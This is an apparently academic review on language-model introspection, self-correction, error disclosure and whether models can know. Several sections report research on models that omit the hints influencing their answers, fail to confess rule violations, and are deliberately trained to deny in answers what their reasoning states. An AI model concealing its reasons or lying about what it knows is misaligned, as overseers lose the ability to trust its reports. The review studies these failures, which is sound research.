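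Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate a disturbance by using an easily readable trace, without any general ability to inspect its own workings. They don't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe. The model's score also depends heavily on where the disturbance is. The finished model scored 89.6 per cent for an injection in the first layer and 37.7 per cent for an equally strong one a few layers later. Because the only answer options were the numbers 1 to 9, the experiment tests whether the model can locate a change, not whether it would detect one.

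The comparison also shows that the requirement for a model to beat an outsider is unclear. The finished model easily beats an outsider who sees only the text, because that outsider can't do better than chance. But an outsider who can read the activations can use the probe, which is more accurate than the model and needs less computation, since it uses layer 24 of 64. The definition in Song and colleagues excludes outsiders with "special knowledge of the situation", which may rule out the probe because it was trained on 288 marked examples. Whether OLMo introspects under this definition therefore depends on what we let the outsider know.

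### Predicting one's own behaviour

Other researchers test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, without planting anything in it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of the reply would be. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models had been trained on the same facts about that behaviour.

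One explanation is that a model internally works out the start of its answer and then reports the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, since other models can't do it, but they don't accept that the model would be representing its own states. Again, they agree with Binder and colleagues that the ability exists but disagree about what to call it.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise the problem that a model may predict itself better than other models do merely because those models are different. They tested 21 open models, without special training, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured which sentence the model gave the higher probability, then asked it which was better English. If models can introspect on their knowledge of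 grammar, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one that differs only in its random starting point.

They found no such advantage. Similarity between models explained how well one model's answers matched another's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing. This result alone doesn't show that the models can't report their own probabilities, since even a perfect report would fit a near-twin's probabilities almost as well. But the models' answers didn't match their own probabilities closely either, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So these models seem to lack this particular ability, though they may still be able to learn a different one through training.

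Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a positive result without special training. Their Introspect-Bench has four tasks:

- predicting a particular word of one's own reply
- predicting what one will choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it
- working out which of five similar questions led to a given reply
- writing clues from which a fresh copy of the model must guess a secret word

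Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, and a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But here too, similarity could explain the result. Two sisters may do well at a guessing game because they make the same associations, without either looking into her own mind, and a copy of a model is more like the original than one sister is like another.

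The dilemmas have a similar weakness. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to predict its eventual choice without reasoning, its answers were closer to that choice than when they asked it to choose immediately. They take this to show that the model has access to its later decisions. But they also found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think leads to a more careful analysis. A model that analyzes the dilemma more carefully will tend to make the choice it would have made after reasoning, even if it has no self-knowledge.

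### States that the text gives away

Researchers can also compute a label from a model's activations and test whether the model learns to predict it from examples. In one experiment, the label described how strongly a remembered fact competed with a false statement in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". Gemma 3 27B predicted one version of the label correctly 48 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the initial encodings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it reached 57 per cent, so predicting the label didn't require access to the model's internal states, even though the label was computed from them.

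The same criticism applies to claims that models can *control* their internal states, since a model can change its activations by writing something different. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) prevented this by making models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on a probe's measure of how positive its activations were. In one set of results, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones, or was random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any real control was small and inconsistent.

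These failures may reflect what models have had a chance to learn. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) notes that ordinary training never shows a model its own internal states, so he trained models to report some of them. For example, many models divide each layer into sub-networks called experts, and he asked models which expert they had ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts in a layer, a guess would almost never be right, and the answer can't be inferred from the text. Geiping found that models could learn to report several facts like this, including how widely they had spread their probabilities over the possible next tokens. He compares the ability to the sense of where one's limbs are, and deliberately doesn't call it introspection. Because these states occur in normal use, reports of them are more relevant to ordinary answers than reports of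 injected concepts are.

### A planted state and a wrong answer

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, Opus 4.1 described it as an accident. But if the researchers also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it described the word as intended. The model seems to have compared the word in its reply with its earlier internal state.

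People catch slips of the finger in a similar way. This kind of check compares the output with the intention, so it can't find a mistake in the intention itself. Once the earlier state matched the wrong word, the model had no mismatch to detect.

An injection adds something foreign to a model's activations, and in the main OLMo experiment the addition was four times as large as a typical activation. When a model makes a mistake by itself, nobody has added anything, and its state may be no more unusual than when it is right. A model could therefore detect every injection without knowing which of its answers were false. It could also detect many of its false answers, for instance by testing a program it had written, without detecting any injections.

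The probes for wrong answers showed that some mistakes leave internal signs. A model with Geiping's training might report that it had spread its probabilities widely over several birthplaces for an actor, which would give a user reason to doubt its answer. But suppose the model's training text repeatedly gave the wrong birthplace, so that the model always gives that birthplace a much higher probability than any other. Even a perfect report of this internal state would not reveal that the answer was wrong.

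## Whether language models correct and disclose their own errors

A chick sexer who has put a chick in the wrong box might feel sure that something is wrong but not know which chick to move, or she might move it without telling the hatchery about the mistake. A language model can also find an error in its own work without correcting it, or correct it without telling anyone.

### A second look

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, critique their answers without any new information, and then answer again. All four did worse after the review, on both school mathematics and common-sense questions. GPT-4's accuracy in mathematics fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent.

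Earlier studies had reported gains from this kind of review, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered an answer that was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 per cent on the common-sense questions, but replacing its wrong answers with random guesses would have brought it to about 88 per cent. Each question has five options, so a model that learns its answer is wrong can pick one of the other four at random, and if that is wrong too, one of the remaining three. This repairs half of its errors on average. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) also distinguished finding an error from correcting it, and reported that the models could repair an error once someone had shown them where it was.

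Suppose a share *a* of a model's first answers are right. If reviewing them corrects a share *R* of the wrong answers and makes a share *H* of the right ones wrong, accuracy changes by (1 − a)R − aH. The first two rows below come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), and the other two from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026).

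| Model and task | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 17% | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions | 89% | 88% | 35% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 79% | 93% | 68% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 13.5% | 20% | 17% | 63% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet only the smaller model became more accurate, because the larger one started with so many right answers that losing 5 per cent of them outweighed its corrections. Zhang tested 29 open models and found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 in mathematics.

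The last row shows that a model can gain from a review even if it isn't very good at finding its errors. DeepSeek changed nearly two-thirds of its right answers on the exam, and its score rose only because it had so many wrong ones to replace. On the logic puzzles, it almost never changed a right answer. These puzzles ask for a set of true and false values that satisfies a formula, which is hard to find but easy to check. All five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on the puzzles, and the review removed about two-thirds of their errors on average. On another benchmark, models also tended to gain more on the parts where answers were easier to check.

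### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the relevant knowledge or fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tries to separate these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3", after which the model may continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. Other items use faulty solutions to longer mathematical problems.

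Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (share correct when the error is the model's) / (share correct when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. The average was 64.5 per cent for 14 open models without special training in reasoning. A model with that blind spot that reached the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the error was the user's would do so only 28.4 per cent of the time when the error was its own. The blind spot was smaller in two closed models that have since been replaced, at 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

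Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the open models by 89.3 per cent on average. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, went from 12 per cent correct to 87 per cent, slightly better than it did with reasoning on. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have had what it needed to correct the error. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which usually show polished answers. The typical example in several ordinary training sets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent, although hardly any of the examples were about mathematics.

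This is good evidence that the models have an unused ability to correct planted errors, but it doesn't show that they had noticed them. A model is expected to reply when a user gives a wrong sum, but the end of its own sentence is a natural place to stop, and it may stop there without having checked anything. Every item also contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model give up a right answer, which was the main problem in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

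Planted errors are also easier to catch than most real ones. They are like a chick that someone else has put in the wrong box, which the sexer would move as soon as she looked. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The models were able to recognise those errors, but they may have been unable to recognise the rest, whether they appeared as the model's own or as the user's.

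Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a disturbance in the model's activations and use a number ρ to measure whether it would grow or fade if the same steps kept repeating. They claim to prove that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" removes the blind spot exactly when the word's effect on the activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

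The second claim fails in the cases it is meant to explain. If ρ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. The threshold is above zero only when ρ is below 1, and in that case their theory predicts no blind spot. In the proof, they also derive that the effect must be *smaller* than the threshold, then conclude that it must be larger. They report that their predictions closely match measured blind spots, but a good match would not repair the proof.

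### Models trained to reason

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, rewarding correct final answers. Tsui found that these reasoning models had little or no blind spot. When given faulty solutions to school problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model trained on reasoning of this kind, was correct 92 per cent of the time when the error was its own and 89 per cent when it was the user's.

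Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have reached one. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight of them on mathematical problems and marked each point where the reasoning arrived at a possible answer. More than 90 per cent of the later reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2 per cent corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 per cent of the total but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

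The 2 per cent figure makes the models look worse at correction than they are, because it includes cases where the first answer was already right. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 75 problems out of 100, and its reflections raise that to 78 without changing any right answer to a wrong one. It has corrected 3 of its 25 errors, or 12 per cent. Kang and colleagues also start counting at the first complete answer, so they leave out any error the model corrected before then.

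Kang and colleagues trained two small models on longer reflections, in which the reasoning continued to a sixth candidate answer instead of stopping at the first. Accuracy rose by about 4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. So training for reasoning has made models much better at recovering from an error planted in their output, but they still fail to correct many of the errors in their own finished answers when they review them.

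### Reasons that go unmentioned

A model can also fail to disclose what led it to an answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them in their explanations. Chen and colleagues later tested six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

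The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right also left out the real cause of their choice, apparently because they were unaware of it. A model's failure to mention a hint may have the same explanation. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might act as a slight bias that builds up throughout the reasoning. If so, there may be no single step at which the model relies on the hint and could report doing so. The researchers propose restarting the reasoning from different points to find where the hint takes effect.

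Young's own experiment comes closer to separating the two kinds of failure, because it compares the reasoning a model writes before answering with its answer. He tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions. The models' overall rates of acknowledging the hints ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. If both figures cover the same cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but left it out of its answer in at least about 59 per cent of them.

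In those cases, the model had registered the hint, but its answer didn't disclose it. Young infers that models systematically suppress such acknowledgments, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and a keyword can show that a model mentioned a hint without showing that it recognised the hint's influence.

### Explanations that help an observer

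An explanation can leave things out and still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's judgment about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If the second model is right 75 per cent of the time without the explanation and 83 per cent with it, its accuracy has risen by 8 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 32 per cent of the possible improvement.

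The 18 models' own explanations produced between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible gain, which was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations produced 35.9 per cent of the possible gain and other models' explanations produced 31.7 per cent, so the other models' explanations were nearly nine-tenths as useful.

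Mayne and colleagues attribute models' advantage in explaining themselves to privileged self-knowledge. But every outside explainer came from a different model family, so the advantage might come from similarity between the explainer and the model being explained, as it might when models predict their own behaviour.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five of the models making predictions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. The explanation left out sex, which seems to have made the difference, but the experiment can't show whether the model had any information about this influence that it could have reported.

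These experiments concern a model's access to the grounds for its answers. A model could accurately explain how it reached a wrong diagnosis, and so help an observer predict its next wrong diagnosis, without giving any sign that either was wrong.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train disclosure directly. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a model it has since replaced, to write a separate report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another model scores the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer itself.

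In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that the counts might not be exact. In its answer, it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the lengths right, and in its confession it admitted that it had failed. The reasoning is separate evidence that the model had registered the problem, which the answer concealed and the confession disclosed.

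OpenAI reports that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model failed to comply and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of faults that went unconfessed would be higher. It would be about 9 per cent if half of the answers were faulty, and 44 per cent if a tenth were. OpenAI's post doesn't give an overall rate for false confessions, in which the model admits to a fault it didn't commit. That rate matters too, because a model that confessed after every answer would never leave a fault unconfessed.

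OpenAI says almost all the misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If that is right, the training has largely solved the problem of reporting, at least on these tests, and the remaining problem is that models don't notice some of their errors. Rewarding honesty can't by itself make a model report a fault it has no sign of. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) also trained models to admit false answers when asked, but it used questions the models could answer correctly, so they were able to recognise the falsehoods.

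### Showing that a model knew

Calling an unreported fault concealment requires evidence that the model had information about the fault. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that such evidence is often missing, even when researchers have trained a model to say something false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. In either case, it is not asserting something it believes to be false.

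They therefore trained 13 models that deny in their answers what they state in their reasoning. One assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when the user asks about this directly, it says that it has no information. Its reasoning states that it knows the user's sex and should deny knowing, so the failure is plainly one of reporting.

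The researchers then tested whether other methods could catch such lies. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. Three methods that used the models' activations or token probabilities typically scored 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the specially trained models. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

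Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in any test of this kind. To confirm that a model believes something it denies, researchers must already be able to detect the belief somewhere, so they can't include lies that leave no detectable trace. When neither a model's answer nor its reasoning mentions a fault in ordinary use, researchers usually can't tell with current methods whether the model missed the fault or hid it.

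## Whether a reliable language model can be said to know

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Forth Bridge opened, and it correctly answers 1890. Most theories of knowledge treat knowing something as a way of believing it, so the model can know the date only if it believes the bridge opened then. If models have no beliefs, they have no unjustified beliefs either, and their wrong answers are more like misprints than mistaken beliefs.

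### Whether models have beliefs

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a range of views on whether models have beliefs. Sceptics, following a 2021 critique by Emily Bender and colleagues, think it is a category error to ascribe beliefs to a model. Fictionalists think we can usefully pretend that models have beliefs, as long as we remember that we are pretending.

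Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to argue that language models only predict tokens because developers train them to predict the next token. The task used to train a system doesn't fully describe what the system does, and later training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Rejecting this argument removes one reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it doesn't show that they have any.

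A belief must also be able to be false. Suppose that flies, and occasionally bees, trigger a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Philosophers usually avoid this result by asking what the state is for. If frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies, the frog is wrong when a bee triggers it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can similarly give a model's states the function of representing the world, because this training rewards factual accuracy. If they are right, a model that gives the wrong date may be misrepresenting the bridge, and not just correctly predicting what people tend to write. Without an account like this, the model would have no false belief to detect.

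Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein accept that models represent things but doubt that they have full beliefs, because a model's answers change with the prompt. A model might say 1890 when asked when the bridge opened, but give an age that implies 1882 when asked how old it is. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much more confident that models have beliefs. They think we are entitled to say literally that a model answered a question. Since they hold that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer, they conclude that we are entitled to ascribe those to models too. But people also say that a search engine answered their question, and few would infer that it has beliefs. David Chalmers takes a middle position and proposes looking inside models for states that resemble beliefs without sharing every feature of human ones.

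Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for counting a model's internal state as a belief. The state should be accurate and consistent with the model's other states, researchers should be able to read it in the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. Current methods don't find states that meet all four. In one test, probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. This is stronger evidence against the probes than against the existence of beliefs, since a bad probe can miss a belief that is there.

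### Other kinds of knowledge

Some philosophers avoid the question about belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes that we judge a model's outputs as claims to knowledge, whatever happens inside it. If a model without tracking data tells a customer that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday, the claim is unjustified. This is a sensible way to criticise a model, but it assesses only whether the claim had adequate support, not whether the model knew anything.

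*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, as Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies denied that neural networks could have it, but Budding replies that language models meet his three constraints of semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. Roughly, we must be able to describe the network's inputs and outputs by what they mean, and a single internal structure must explain a whole pattern of them. A model with such a structure for European capitals would have tacit knowledge of them. The constraints don't mention justification, so a model could meet them and still lack the kind of knowledge that reliabilists and their critics disagree about.

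Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul propose the concept of *instrumental knowledge* for what a model has when it works out the structure of a task well enough to give appropriate outputs. They think models may also have some of the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object that this treats models as agents. A street map contains a lot of information about a city, but it is the person holding the map who knows the way. A critic who thinks that knowers must be able to detect their errors can accept that models have instrumental knowledge, because his claim is about a different kind of knowledge.

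### A model that is right 930 times in 1,000

To apply the theories of justification, we can assume that models have beliefs, or something close enough. Suppose a model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 930 right. It adds a warning to 50 answers, of which 30 are wrong and 20 are right. Of the 950 answers without a warning, 910 are right, including the bridge's date.

About 96 per cent of the model's unflagged answers are right, which is presumably enough for a simple reliabilist to count its belief about the bridge as justified. Since the belief is also true, and nothing suggests the model was right by luck, she should say that the model knows the date. The 40 wrong answers it gives without warning don't change that verdict.

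But the verdict depends on which process we choose, as it did for the forester. Suppose 100 of the unflagged answers are dates, and the model gets only 70 of them right.

| Process | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
| Answering without a warning | 950 | 910 | 95.8% |
| Giving a date without a warning | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Answering other questions without a warning | 850 | 840 | 98.8% |

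If the relevant process is *giving a date without a warning*, it is much less clear that the belief is justified. Lyons would ask which algorithm the model used, and we can't tell that from the fact that one network produced all the answers. The model may have recalled the bridge's date but filled in other dates with a plausible year. Those would be different processes, and the 70 per cent figure would be an average over both. Developers can also run the same model on the same question thousands of times, with different wordings and temperatures. If it says 1890 on only 60 per cent of those runs, we have to decide whether the process is the original run or the whole set, a choice that rarely arises with people.

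Goldman would also ask whether an available and reliable check would have led the model to drop its belief. Suppose that when someone asks "Are you sure?", the model withdraws 20 of its 40 unflagged errors and 10 of its 910 unflagged right answers. If the bridge's date is among the 900 right answers the model keeps, this check doesn't affect the belief's justification. If the date is among the 10 it withdraws, the justification may be defeated even though the belief is true, depending on whether the check counts as reliable when only two-thirds of the withdrawals are correct.

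The answer also depends on whether a review that only a user can start counts as *available* to the model. Some models correct an error once somebody adds the word "Wait", but don't add the word themselves. A person who has a relevant memory but needs a reminder is in a similar position, and it isn't clear what Goldman should say about her. A probe that researchers run on the model's activations clearly isn't available, because the model can't use it, so what the probe would have found doesn't defeat the model's belief.

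An internalist who demands access to reliability will ask what reason the model has to trust its answer. A model that starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones can't keep a diary as Norman did, but its developers can put its results in the prompt. If it can understand the results and take them into account, it seems to have what Norman gained, although it has to trust the developers. If the model doesn't have the results, this internalist will say its belief about the bridge is unjustified. Its 50 warnings don't change that, because the model has no more reason to trust its warnings than its answers.

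Developers could therefore meet the internalist's demand by adding a sentence to the prompt, but the 40 unflagged errors would remain.

### What a user needs to know about the model

A person can learn the temperature from a thermometer even though the thermometer knows nothing. She might learn the bridge's date from a model in the same way, whatever we decide about the model's beliefs.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, develops this idea for algorithms that are too complicated for anybody to follow. On his *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. People can recognise a reliable algorithm by three kinds of indicator:

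- *Technical performance*, such as low error rates on new data and a history of success with similar methods.
- *Scientific practice*, such as whether experts helped to build the algorithm and whether it uses sound concepts from their field.
- *Social assessment*, such as debate among researchers and attempts to repeat the results.

Durán compares this with the way people came to trust microscopes. He accepts that no indicator is decisive, that he hasn't explained how to weigh them when they conflict, and that an algorithm may be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best diagnosis of local doctors. (The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, of course.)

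Durán's definition leaves open how much the user has to know. Suppose Ines has read the model's test results, while Tom picked the same model at random from ten, not knowing that the other nine are right only half the time. The model is equally reliable for both of them, so on his definition both are justified in believing that the bridge opened in 1890. But Tom is in much the same position as Norman. If his process is *believing a model picked at random from these ten*, it is only about 55 per cent reliable. Through the test results, Ines has access to the model's reliability, even if the model itself does not.

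Durán's main example of a bad algorithm is a 2016 system that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from photographs of their faces. He takes its AUROC of 0.954 to mean that it classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, although AUROC does not measure the share of correct classifications. He argues that the system was still unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that it ignored. This is awkward for a definition that counts an algorithm as reliable if it usually produces true outputs.

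A reliabilist can condemn the system more simply. About 730 of the 1,850 photographs were of people who were wanted or had been convicted. Suppose the system was right about 95 per cent of each group, and police used it in a town of 10,000 people with 100 criminals. It would pick out 95 of the criminals and 495 other people, so only 16 per cent of those it labelled criminals would be criminals. The scientific indicators are still useful because they can warn people that a test record won't carry over to a new setting.

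### The case for seeing inside

Those who require transparency think a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if somebody can show how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to accept that explanation. A program called LIME, for example, can explain another program's diagnosis of flu by showing that sneezing and headache counted for it and lack of fatigue counted against it.

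Their best argument is that a good record doesn't show that an algorithm is right for good reasons. If the face classifier turned out to be responding to people's collars, we would have good reason to distrust it, even though its test results might never have revealed the fault. Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of transparency could say something like this. An explanation is also about the particular case, while Ines's 96 per cent is the same for every unflagged answer.

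Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* replies that transparency leads to a regress and to bootstrapping. LIME is itself an algorithm, so we need a reason to trust its explanations. If we have to look inside LIME too, the regress has started. If we may rely on LIME's record instead, it is hard to see why we may not rely on the record of the program it explains. This is a good reply to the claim that transparency is always necessary, but it doesn't show that transparency is useless. LIME and the program it explains may have different faults, and a second source can expose an error even if nobody has looked inside it.

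Smart, James and colleagues (2020) distinguish epistemic from moral justification in *Why reliabilism is not enough*. A court that keeps someone in prison because of a computer's score may owe him an explanation, however accurate the score is. This is a strong argument for transparency in courts, but it concerns what the judge may do to the prisoner. She could still be justified in believing the score.

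### Checks that other people run

Suppose a separate program issues the 50 warnings, catching the same 30 errors and raising the same 20 false alarms. Nothing changes for Ines, since 910 of the 950 unflagged answers are still right. For her purposes, an outside check can fully replace the model's own error detection if it doesn't share the model's faults.

Having others check a model's answers can't give the model the ability to detect its own mistakes. If a colleague catches some of the hatchery woman's mistakes, she still can't detect them herself, so a critic who thinks knowledge requires that ability will say she doesn't know. He might accept, however, that she and her colleague have the knowledge together.

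Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the person and the AI system as one process. They use *complementarity* to mean that the two together make fewer errors than either would alone. Suppose Ines would get 800 of the 1,000 questions right without the model. With it, she accepts the 950 unflagged answers and looks up the other 50, getting 45 of those right. Together they get 955 right, more than the 800 she would get alone or the 930 the model would. Ferrario and colleagues take past results like this as evidence that the pair is a reliable process.

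They also point out the measure's limits. It compares the pair only with its members, so a pair that gets 300 right would pass if its members got 200 and 250 right alone. It also requires knowing the correct answers, so Ines can't use it to decide whether to trust today's answer. In this example, the model failed to flag 40 of the pair's 45 errors, and Ines had no reason to look them up.

If anyone knows the bridge's date here, Ines does. She believes it, the process is reliable, and she has reason to think it is reliable. Saying that the pair knows it too adds little. Group knowledge is a more useful idea in cases where no single person has all the reasons. For example, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. Building and judging a system like that takes programmers, chemists and doctors, who each have to rely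 on work they couldn't check themselves.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also thinks that justification is spread across groups, but holds that only reflective justification produces knowledge. On this view, a model reliably passes on information that people have already established by reflection. That describes the bridge's date well, but it is less convincing as a general account of what machines can contribute, since AlphaFold, which is not a language model, can predict a protein's structure even when no similar structure is known.

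Hila allows that a person who can't judge a claim directly may judge the reliability of its source instead, as Ines does. The worry is that errors could go unnoticed if people stopped doing either. If historians relied on models for dates, and developers tested the models against the historians' writing, the models and the historians would agree more and more often, and a wrong date could pass every check.

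A group can also have information about an error that doesn't reach the person who needs it. Suppose a company discovers that the model it runs gets only 70 per cent of its unflagged dates right, and keeps this to itself. On Goldman's account, Ines's belief about the bridge is not defeated, because she can't consult a report she has never heard of. An internalist will probably agree that she is still justified, since the results she has read are good. But a reliabilist who thinks the relevant process is *believing the model's dates* may say that her belief was never justified. If the company tells her, all three should agree that she needs to look up the date.
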